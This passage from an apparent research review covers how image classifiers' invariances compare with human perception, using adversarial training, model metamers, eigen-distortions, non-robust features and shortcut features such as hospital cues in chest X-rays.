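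### Attempts to balance the two errors

The most direct approach is to train on both kinds of adversarial example. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, did this on MNIST, using 500 invariance-based examples that ten people had labelled. They tested the networks on hand-made examples from Tramèr and colleagues:

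| Training | Unaltered digits | Perturbation-based examples | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance-based | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both gave the best compromise, but the resulting network still did worse than the ordinary one on invariance-based examples. Human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues continued training the ordinary network on examples labelled by the program that made them, the network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

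Collecting human labels for every altered picture during training is impractical for larger datasets, so *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses substitutes for those labels. It aims to make CIFAR-10 networks withstand changes of 16/255, which can make a frog look partly like a deer. Standard adversarial training still trains the network to answer "frog" for such a picture. Doubling the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered one standard method's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81.1% to 64.9%.

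The method alternates between training on two kinds of altered picture. The first kind comes from an attack with an LPIPS-based penalty for changing how the picture looks, and the network learns to keep its original prediction for these pictures. The second kind comes from an attack without that penalty. For these, the network learns a blend of its original prediction and its prediction for an even more strongly altered version, so its answer can move towards "deer".

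The method improved robustness at both limits. But it uses the network's own predictions instead of people's labels, and the evaluation measured accuracy and robustness without testing whether the network changes its label when people change theirs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) instead adds a loss on distances between representations, and reports better accuracy on invariance-based examples with little reduction in robustness.

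Balasubramanian and colleagues expect the problem to be difficult to fix, because their search found regions extending towards pictures of every class they tried. Extra training on geese and terriers might be enough if the region for "goose" extended only towards terriers, but there are far too many combinations to train on each separately.

### Are the swapped pictures a fair test?

One objection to the swaps is that no camera would produce such pictures. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that swapped pictures follow the same distribution as real ones if the logits and nuisance variables are independent:

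P(z_s, z_n) = P(z_s) P(z_n)

This condition fails after ordinary training in their own MNIST results. The logits give the wrong digit for 0.39% of test pictures, and the classifier trained on the nuisance variables does so for 0.34%. The two predictions can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most 0.73% of test pictures. But they always disagree when the logits of a correctly classified 3 are combined with the nuisance variables of a correctly classified 7. The swap therefore creates a combination that almost never occurs in real data, even if the picture looks like an ordinary 7.

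It's true that the swaps don't show how often a network will make mistakes on ordinary photographs. But people can still label the swapped pictures easily, so the network's answer is wrong by the standard the task is meant to follow. Networks also make large errors on shiftMNIST, which involves no swapping, only removing a pixel or changing a background. How much the problem matters depends on whether conditions will change or someone will deliberately try to cause mistakes.

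#### How the logits can still reveal the picture

The objection also explains how the swaps can be compatible with Teterwak and colleagues' detailed reconstructions from logits. Almost any picture can have the logits of a given beagle photograph, but the swaps range over all possible inputs, whereas the decoder learned which real photographs go with which logits. Logits can nearly determine a real photograph even though countless artificial pictures share them, just as the first coordinate determines a point on the curve (t, t²) even though countless points off the curve share it.

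For a swapped picture that looks like a bus but has a beagle's logits, the decoder would reconstruct the beagle, because it receives only the logits and random noise. A faithful reconstruction therefore shows that the logits contain a lot of information about ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show that the network would respond to an unusual change in the picture.

Teterwak and colleagues observed a milder version of this failure. They altered photographs with an ordinary adversarial attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.1, then reconstructed the images from the logits. With the standard ResNet-152, the reconstruction of an attacked fire engine had a different colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine. With the robust network, the attack did little harm to the reconstructions.

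This seems to conflict with the finding that robust networks are more invariant. Tramèr and colleagues discuss the apparent conflict and cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard to give pictures of different classes nearly the same logits in a robust network. Both findings can hold because logits can change without changing the predicted class. If a small alteration turns a 3 into a 5 and moves the two logits from (9, 1) to (5, 4), a decoder can detect the difference, but the network still classifies the picture as a 3.

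## Whether people recognise the images a network treats as equivalent

A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light, although the two contain different wavelengths. Vision scientists use the term metamers for stimuli that differ physically but that an observer can't tell apart. The eye measures colour with three types of sensor, and each adds up the light weighted by its sensitivity to each wavelength. If we describe a light by its strength at 31 wavelengths, the eye reduces 31 numbers to three. The light can then change in 28 independent directions without changing the sensors' responses. These directions span a null space, like that of a classifier's last layer.

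Studying such matches led scientists to discover that human colour vision has three types of sensor, as Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) recount in *MAME*. Researchers have since used metamers to study later stages of vision. Freeman and others, for example, used a texture model to generate metamers for a middle stage of human visual processing. Texture models typically keep statistics of a picture, such as which edges tend to occur together, and discard exact positions.

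Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image synthesised to give nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural reference image. If a network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to recognise its metamers. The synthesis doesn't deliberately make the image look different to people, as a search for invariance-based adversarial examples does.

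### Why the test uses recognition

In the classical test, an observer looks at two stimuli and says whether they are the same. Feather and colleagues consider this test too strict for a network trained on one task. A person comparing two pictures can use any difference they can see, even one that doesn't help identify the object. Suppose a network ignores the position of each blade of grass behind a beagle. People might notice that the grass had changed, but they would still see a beagle in both pictures, so this invariance would not harm the network's ability to recognise dogs.

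They therefore asked people to name the object. A network that fails this easier test also fails the classical one, because someone who can't recognise a metamer can distinguish it from the original photograph.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A network that copied its input from layer to layer would pass, because its only metamer would be the original photograph, but it couldn't explain how people recognise anything. Failing shows that the representation can't fully account for how people recognise objects, though the brain may still have a similar one.

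### Generating and checking the metamers

The method has three steps:

1. Start from random noise, so that the starting point doesn't favour any class of object, and search for an image that matches a photograph's activations at one layer, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi did.
2. Check that the activations match far better than those of randomly chosen pairs of training images. The match has to pass on three measures: two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio.
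3. Accept the image only if the network assigns it the same class as the photograph.

Feather and colleagues used no natural image prior, because a prior can hide how much the network's invariances differ from human ones. In networks with shortcut connections, they matched only layers where all the branches meet, so that every later layer would match too.

Two experiments tested ten standard visual networks. The first had 22 participants and five networks trained on ImageNet, and the second had 21 participants and five networks trained on larger datasets. Participants saw an image followed by a patch of noise, then chose one of 16 icons, such as a dog or a chair. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

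### What people recognised

Metamers from early layers closely resembled the photographs, and people recognised them well. People became less accurate with metamers from deeper layers and were near chance at the latest layers, even though the networks classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them showed no reliable pattern.

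The correlations between activations were generally close to 1, and the remaining variation in match quality didn't predict which metamers people recognised, so poor matches don't explain this result. Other ways of running the search changed how the images looked, but people still recognised few of them. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave a similar result, with late-layer metamers that sounded like noise.

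Training on class labels doesn't seem to be the cause either. Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels to give similar representations to different crops of the same picture. Some had more recognisable metamers in their middle layers than comparable supervised networks, but recognition again approached chance in the final layers. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't make the metamers more recognisable.

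In the first comparison, people recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained networks significantly more often than those from the standard networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size gave no such benefit. It wasn't obvious that adversarial training would help, because it teaches a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore, which needn't remove the invariances that people lack. Late-layer metamers from the adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. The 16-way choice also makes the metamers seem more recognisable than they are, since even a badly distorted image may be enough to rule out most of the options.

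More robust networks didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks about equally well, but one had much more recognisable metamers. That version blurs its feature maps before shrinking them, to prevent fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. The benefit was mostly in the middle layers.

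Scores for predicting brain activity also did not identify the networks with the most recognisable metamers. Three of the first five networks ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of such predictions at the time of the experiments. Across 26 networks, the correlations between benchmark scores and metamer recognition were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Invariances specific to one network

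Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Most of the others failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of the visual networks, how often people recognised a layer's metamers correlated strongly with how often other networks did.

They conclude that many of the invariances are idiosyncratic, meaning that they belong to a particular network and aren't required by the task. Any good classifier has to recognise a dog wherever it is on the lawn, but the task doesn't require a network to represent one particular pattern of static the same way as a photograph of a dog. If the metamers differed from the photographs only in ways that every good classifier must ignore, the other networks would have recognised them.

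The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It includes both early layers, whose metamers nearly everyone recognises, and late layers, whose metamers hardly anyone recognises, so depth alone would produce much of it. Other networks' failure to recognise late-layer metamers supports the conclusion more directly, but it may have another cause, since networks often misclassify noisy pictures that people can still recognise.

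Other networks recognised the metamers of robust networks more often than those of standard networks. This suggests that adversarial training removes some idiosyncratic invariances. If it had mainly replaced them with new idiosyncratic ones, other networks should have recognised the metamers no more often than before.

People might also have invariances that differ from one person to the next. Researchers can't run the same search on a brain to check, because it requires access to internal responses. Feather and colleagues argue that such invariances aren't inevitable in a recognition system, since changes to training and architecture reduce them in networks. This makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that people have fewer of them than networks do.

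### Inverting robust networks without a prior

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, had already found a large difference between standard and robust networks. They took a source photograph x₁ and a target photograph x₂, and searched for the change δ that minimises

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

where R is the representation in the penultimate layer. With a standard ResNet-50, the search produced an image that still looked like the source but had nearly the same representation as the target. With a robust ResNet-50, the result resembled the target, whichever source they started from. The method also worked for pictures of classes outside the training data.

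They then limited how much the pixels could change. A small change to the source image brought its representation close to the target's in the standard network, but in the robust network this happened only when the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in its training. Adversarial training therefore also affects how the network represents images changed by much more than those perturbations.

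Engstrom and colleagues treat adversarial training as a kind of prior. The programmer chooses a set of changes that people ignore, and training pushes the network towards features that are also insensitive to them. Their search for equivalent images used no natural image prior, but they judged the results by eye. Later experiments with human participants confirm the advantage of robust networks but show that much of the difference from human vision remains.

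### How the choice of loss changes the verdict

By 2021, researchers had reached conflicting conclusions. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, describe a 2019 study by Feather and others which found that late layers of standard networks shared no invariances with people. Searches with natural image priors, such as Mahendran and Vedaldi's, seemed to show that late layers do represent recognisable content. Nanda and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to the loss. As in Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, it can include a penalty on the image as well as the distance from the target photograph's representation. They compared three versions of the loss:

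- With no penalty, the search only has to match the representation.
- A human-leaning penalty favours smooth images that look more natural.
- An adversarial penalty favours images that differ from the target according to LPIPS, the measure of visual distance based on a trained network's features.

All three searches start from noise. The score is the percentage of final images that are closer to the target than to the starting noise, with LPIPS as the judge:

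| ImageNet network | No penalty | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Robust VGG16 | 56% | 56% | 11% |
| Standard VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The robust ResNet-50 always scores higher than the standard version when both are tested with the same loss. But if the robust network were tested with the adversarial penalty and the standard one with the human-leaning penalty, their scores would be 14% and 16%, which would suggest that adversarial training made no difference. Nanda and colleagues recommend using no penalty when comparing networks.

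The exact percentages are unreliable because they average four versions of LPIPS, whose results differed so much that the standard deviation for the robust ResNet-50 was about 35 percentage points without a penalty. Nanda and colleagues also asked people the same question about the images made without a penalty. People judged 99.5% of the robust ResNet-50's images to be closer to the target, compared with 54% for LPIPS. For the standard network, people chose the target 5% of the time.

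Another problem with the adversarial column is that the same kind of measure both guides the search and scores the result. LPIPS may rate some of these images as unlike the target even though they still look like it to people. Nanda and colleagues show examples that look nothing like the target, but they didn't run the survey on images made with this penalty. The low scores are good evidence that a search can find worse images, but weaker evidence of how often people would fail to see the resemblance.

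A network can score 99.5% on this test even if people couldn't name the objects in its images, because an image needs only roughly the right colours and shapes to look more like a photograph of a dog than like random noise. This helps explain why the robust networks scored almost perfectly here but did less well in the 16-way recognition test.

The survey also found large differences between robust networks. On CIFAR-10, the robust ResNet-18 and VGG16 had similar accuracy on unaltered pictures (81% and 80%) and on attacked ones (51% and 48%). But people judged 96% of the ResNet-18's images closer to the target, compared with 39% of the VGG16's.

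### The network's invariances or the search procedure?

One reading of this evidence is that unnatural metamers show what the network ignores, because a search can't create an equivalence that the network doesn't have. If a noisy image and a photograph of a dog produce nearly the same late-layer activations, that is a fact about the network, however the researchers found the noisy image. Feather and colleagues similarly argue that their search may not sample all metamers evenly, which could exaggerate or hide differences between networks, but that uneven sampling can't explain why unrecognisable metamers exist at all.

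The other interpretation is that the images mostly reflect the search procedure. The images that produce a given representation may include photographs, static and much else, and the search returns whichever it reaches first. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment on a standard network, starting the search from another photograph produced an image that looked like that photograph. A standard network's metamers therefore look noisy largely because the search starts from noise, though their equivalence to the original image is a property of the network.

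The search method seems to explain only part of the difference between networks. Feather and colleagues added Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty to the search on AlexNet so that it would favour more natural images. People then recognised more of the standard network's metamers, but still fewer than they recognised of the robust version's metamers, which were made without the penalty.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) changed the search much more. Its evolutionary algorithm tries to find the most distant image that still produces the same class score, whereas a metamer search stops at any image that matches. The algorithm measures distance in pixels or in the activations of a middle or late layer. The images come from Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 decoder, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a natural-looking picture. The algorithm repeatedly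 alters the list and keeps the best results.

Twenty-five people sorted the resulting images into 12 categories. They recognised the robust ResNet-50's images more often than the standard network's, so the advantage of robust networks held under a very different search. The earlier effect of depth did not hold for both networks. When the search changed a late layer instead of the pixels, the standard network's images became easier to recognise and the robust network's became harder, which narrowed the gap. The depths aren't directly comparable with those in the metamer experiments, because Tausani and colleagues varied the layer they changed and held only one output fixed. But their result is evidence against a general rule that people and networks agree less at greater depth.

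#### What each reading predicts about photographs

The two readings lead to different predictions about photographs. If metamers are a good guide to how a network handles photographs, some photographs with nearly identical late-layer activations should show different objects, and networks with less recognisable metamers should make more mistakes of this kind. If metamers mostly come from regions of image space that contain no photographs, photographs with nearly identical activations should look alike in the ways that matter to people. A network's metamer score would then be a poor guide to its errors on photographs.

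Feather and colleagues compared metamer recognition with accuracy on two benchmarks of unusual pictures, including line drawings and silhouettes. Across 26 networks, the correlations were −0.16 and −0.17, and neither was significant. This fits the second prediction, but the test is incomplete because the benchmarks mainly measure whether a network still classifies an object correctly when the style changes. Excessive invariance would cause errors when the object changes but the activations stay the same.

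Teterwak and colleagues' detailed reconstructions also support the second reading for ordinary photographs, because their decoder could recover colours and textures from the logits. A more direct test would search a large collection of photographs for pairs with nearly identical activations and ask people to label both. None of these studies did this. Until one does, unrecognisable metamers are strong evidence about how a network responds to deliberately designed inputs, but only weak evidence about how often it confuses photographs.

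### Matching several networks at once

If many invariances are specific to a single network, an image that matches a photograph in several networks at once should be easier to recognise, because each added network rules out some images that match in the others. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this with groups of three or four networks in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their program adjusts an image for ten steps to match the photograph's activations in one network, moves to the next network, and repeats the cycle up to 4,000 times. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

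They then tested the images on about 25 networks not used in the search. Groups of convolutional networks, both standard and robust, produced recognisable images even from late layers. The test networks assigned the expected class to about 42% of the late-layer images, though with wide variation, compared with less than 20% in most of the earlier experiments.

This supports the idea of idiosyncratic invariances, but matching four networks also imposes many more constraints than matching one, which should bring the image closer to the photograph even if the networks' invariances are much the same. A fairer comparison would match a similar number of activations within one network, for example by using several of its layers.

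Lukas and colleagues also tested four vision transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-S, Swin-B and XCiT-S). Images generated from the late layers of the standard versions looked unnatural, and other networks rarely recognised them. Those from the robust versions looked very natural, but other networks still recognised them poorly. An image can therefore look natural without preserving what other networks use to identify the object.

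They conclude that convolutional networks produce more human-like metamers than transformers do. However, they judged the metamers using only other networks and automatic measures of image quality, with no human participants. Feather and colleagues found that networks and people tend to agree about metamers, but most of their evidence came from images made to match a single network. The poor results for robust transformers may be due as much to the judging networks as to the images.

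Tausani and colleagues also used only networks to test recognition when they applied their method to two versions of ViT-B, one trained on ImageNet and one on captions through CLIP. Changing the pixels as much as possible produced images that other networks recognised poorly. Changing a middle or late layer instead produced more recognisable images, with little difference between the two depths. The CLIP version did slightly better throughout.

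### Letting people steer the search

In the searches so far, researchers found images that a network treats as equivalent and then tested whether people agree. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) reversed this procedure in the first version of *MAME* (multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration). They used people's answers to find where people stop seeing a changing image as the same, and used the network only to supply the directions in which the image changes.

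They took these directions from an early, a middle and a late layer of a robust ResNet-50. For each layer, they computed a Gram matrix:

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

where F_ik is the response of filter i at position k. Each entry measures how strongly two filters respond in the same places, added up over the whole picture, so the matrix describes texture and ignores position. A statistical method called independent component analysis then found directions in which these matrices vary across 1,000 natural images. Kamao and colleagues chose three directions per layer and followed each of them both ways.

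Eight people took part. In each trial, they saw the original image and an altered one in random order, followed by a repeat of one of them, and said which of the two had been repeated. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second at one of three distances from the point where they were looking. The program made the alteration smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. The size of the alteration therefore settles where two correct answers in a row have a probability of 0.5, so each answer is correct with probability √0.5, or about 71%. Each participant completed 25 trials in each of 54 conditions, or 1,350 in total.

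Alterations based on the early layer had to be larger before people noticed them. At the closest viewing position, the threshold was 50.7 standard deviations across natural images for the early layer, 0.51 for the middle one and 0.17 for the late one. These values aren't comparable between layers, because the directions account for different shares of each layer's variation. Kamao and colleagues therefore also compared the original and altered images using four other measures, including contrast and LPIPS, and all four showed the same general trend.

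They conclude that the network's early processing matches human vision less well than its later processing. Early layers did best in the metamer experiments, but the two results are compatible because the methods detect opposite mismatches. A metamer leaves the network's activations almost unchanged, so if people can't recognise it, they are using information that the network ignores. MAME changes the network's features until a person notices, so a high threshold means that the network registers something people ignore. An early layer that records fine detail people can't see can therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second.

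The method also can't map all human metamers, because it covers only a few directions, which the network determines. Changes in position, for example, have little effect on a Gram matrix, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people notice them.

### Comparing networks through small distortions

Other researchers compare people and networks using small distortions of a single picture. Berardino and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, compute the distortions to which a model is most and least sensitive. For a small distortion ε, the model's sensitivity is

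d(ε) = √(εᵀIε)

where I is the Fisher information matrix, here with respect to the pixels. If we add the same amount of random noise to each activation, d(ε) is proportional to how far the distortion moves the representation. The most and least sensitive directions are the eigenvectors of I with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, hence the name eigen-distortions. They give a prediction that people can test: the first distortion should be easy to see and the second hard to see, when both have the same size in pixels.

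Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, recount that several models predicted human ratings of image quality equally well but had very different eigen-distortions. People's judgements of these distortions best matched a model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, an early relay between the eye and the visual cortex.

Testing N models this way takes 2N distortions per picture, which soon becomes impractical with human participants. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues instead look for a single pair, ε₁ and ε₂, that makes the models disagree as much as possible. They maximise the variance, across models, of

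log [d(ε₁) / d(ε₂)]

Suppose model A has sensitivities of 10 and 1 to the two distortions, and model B has 1 and 10. In base 10, the log ratios are 1 and −1, so the pair separates the models clearly. If a person can see ε₁ at a tenth of the strength needed for ε₂, the person's log ratio is also 1, which matches model A. Researchers could then discard the models whose log ratios are furthest from people's and compute a new pair for the rest. If each round removed half the models, 64 models would take 12 distortions instead of 128.

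Across 100 photographs, the pairs showed that AlexNet was consistently more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast areas, and ResNet-50 to changes in smooth areas such as a plain background. When Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues added robust versions of both networks to the comparison, the main difference was between types of training. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to unstructured noise, while most layers of the robust networks were more sensitive to smooth changes of colour and shading around objects.

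These results compare networks with each other. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues made only informal visual comparisons with human perception, and only for four simple models of early vision. The calculation also holds only very close to the original picture, so it can't detect metamers far from it. A distortion that people see easily but that barely changes a network's response would be a small-scale version of the same mismatch.

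Researchers have already measured which colours people can't tell apart from a given colour, and they usually draw the region these colours form as an ellipse. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) compared these ellipses with the corresponding regions for more than 50 pretrained encoders, both convolutional networks and vision transformers. They scored the overlap by dividing the area two regions share by the total area they cover. The best average was below 0.25, and agreement was generally weak in every family of models. A region entirely inside another four times its size would score 0.25, so a low score can mean that an encoder is more sensitive to colour than people are, less sensitive, or sensitive to different changes.

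## Whether the output depends on features people care about

A classifier that labels thousands of unfamiliar photographs correctly seems to have learned what its classes look like. The reasoning behind this impression has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The classifier is accurate on held-out pictures, which it did not see during training.
2. Only the features that people use to recognise objects could make it so accurate.
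3. Its output therefore depends on those features.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is easy to check, but the second is about the pictures and can be false even when the accuracy is real. Held-out pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures, so a clue found throughout the collection raises accuracy on both. Researchers deliberately added such clues to shiftMNIST, in the form of extra pixels and backgrounds. Other experiments have looked for them in ordinary collections.

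### Learning from features people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested how accurate a network can become without any help from visible content. They define a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

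E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero. It is robustly useful if it remains useful after the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

for some γ above zero. Suppose that a feature is always 1 or −1 and matches the label for 60% of pictures. The first average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the feature is useful. If a tiny change to the pixels can always reverse its sign, the second average is −1, and the feature is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature, because its loss contains no term for how easily a feature can be disturbed.

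To isolate the non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in four steps:

1. Take a training picture, such as one of a dog, and choose a new class at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly, until a standard network classifies the picture as a cat. To a person, it still shows a dog.
3. Add the altered picture to the new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these pictures only, then test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

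In a second version, every class always received the same new label, so that all dogs became "cats", for example. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test pictures for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, a part of ImageNet sorted into broader classes:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
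| Altered pictures, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, every label in the altered sets looks wrong. An image's visible content is almost unrelated to its label in the random-label set and misleading in the fixed-label set, because a network that learned to call dog shapes "cat" would misclassify ordinary dogs. Even so, the network trained on the fixed-label set was right more than four times as often on CIFAR-10 as random guessing.

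The second premise is false as a general claim, because a classifier can reach fairly high accuracy using only features that people can't see. But those features weren't enough to reach 95.3%, so much of an ordinary network's accuracy may still depend on visible features.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set from matched images. They altered each unrelated starting picture until it matched a target picture in a standard network's penultimate layer, then gave it the target's label. As in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, the results mostly resembled the starting pictures, but networks trained on them classified ordinary pictures well, even when their architecture differed from that of the network used for matching. So some of the features that make a strange image equivalent to a photograph inside one network carry real information about the class, and other networks can learn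 them too. This qualifies the evidence from metamers that many invariances are specific to a single network.

#### How general are these features?

One objection is that the small changes might slightly alter visible features in the direction of the new class, and that the new network might learn from this leakage. Ilyas and colleagues cite a reply by Goh, who found that leakage can account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. Leakage can't explain the result with fixed labels, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

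Another reply is that some adversarial examples don't exploit useful features. Nakkiran constructed examples of this kind, and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". So a tiny change that fools a network may have altered a predictive feature, or it may only have exploited a flaw in the network's boundary between classes.

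Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under many training methods. They made pictures containing only the non-robust features of a supervised network, then used them to train networks with and without labels. For each method, they measured a linear probe's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy after training on natural pictures. On a small version of ImageNet, non-robust features gave 64.5% with supervised training, but only 14.1% with a diffusion model. Robust features gave 88.0% and 86.1%.

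Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This is a good reason not to treat them as a general description of the objects, but it doesn't make the second premise true, because that premise concerns the accuracy of a classifier trained on labels, and such classifiers can use these features. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the supposedly robust pictures had limited resistance to stronger attacks, so a dataset divides less cleanly into robust and non-robust features than the original experiment suggests.

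#### The same experiment on medical pictures

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of small medical images. Networks trained only on non-robust features reached 59.2% accuracy in classifying tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% in detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

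They also compared ordinary with adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features. Each network was tested on normal pictures and on pictures with added noise, blur, changed contrast or similar corruptions:

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, normal | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, normal | 82.9% | 72.6% |
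| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Ordinary training gave higher accuracy on normal pictures in both collections, so someone who looked only at that accuracy would choose the network that fails more often when the pictures change. In the pneumonia collection, however, adversarial training did not help with corrupted pictures. Mouton and colleagues used 32 by 32 pixel pictures and artificial corruptions. They did not train any network to cope with those corruptions, and such training might have narrowed the gap.

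Non-robust features may also cause mistakes on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images that robust networks classify more accurately than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features.

### A clue that identifies the hospital

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change, and it can be visible. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, documented a case with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

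They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen picture with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on pictures from Mount Sinai and the NIH had the following results:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| New pictures from both training hospitals, mixed | 0.931 |
| New pictures from Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
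| New pictures from the NIH only | 0.733 |
| Pictures from Indiana | 0.815 |
| Both training hospitals, ranked by hospital alone | 0.861 |

The AUC of 0.861 in the last row comes from scoring every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays. This works because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. A network can learn the same rule if it can recognise the hospital, and a second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sources.

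The AUC of 0.931 therefore overstated how well the network distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones. When all the patients come from one hospital, the network can't use the hospital as a clue, and the AUC falls to about 0.8 or lower. The network did about as well in Indiana as within Mount Sinai, so it had learned something about pneumonia that carried over to Indiana. The Indiana estimate is imprecise because only 39 of the pictures from there showed pneumonia.

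A network's ability to recognise the hospital doesn't establish that the pneumonia network used this information. Zech and colleagues therefore assembled training sets of 20,000 patients in which pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or far more common at one of them. When it was equally common, the network performed consistently on the training hospitals and in Indiana. When the rates differed about tenfold, the network did better on new pictures from the training hospitals, but not on pictures from Indiana. This is strong evidence that networks use differences between hospitals, though Zech and colleagues say they couldn't assess every factor that made the hospitals' pictures different.

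*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a similar problem in networks that lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists other cases, including networks that relied on chest drains to identify a collapsed lung. Doctors insert chest drains to treat the condition, so a network that relies on them will do worst on patients who haven't been treated yet. *SHORTKIT-ML* also warns that a shortcut stored in a pretrained network can spread to every task built on it.

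### Shape, texture and the tests that separate them

The best-known dispute about what classifiers use concerns texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

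The same work also reports results for BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 in which each feature depends on only a small patch of the picture, so the network can't take in an object's overall shape. With patches 33 pixels wide, the correct ImageNet class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 86.4% of pictures. With 9-pixel patches the figure was still 70.0%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. High accuracy on ImageNet therefore doesn't require the overall shapes that people rely on.

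Geirhos and colleagues also showed that this preference isn't built into the architecture. They replaced the textures in ImageNet with those of randomly chosen paintings and trained a ResNet-50 on the altered images. It classified by shape 81% of the time, although its top-choice accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1% to 60.2%.

#### Problems with the conflict test

Later work found faults in the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the added texture filled the background as well as the object, so it covered more area than the shape. The "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline. People had answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

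The background strongly affects a network's measured shape preference. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background and left it on the object. This raised the measured shape preference of ordinary networks about as much as training on pictures with altered textures did, although the networks had not changed.

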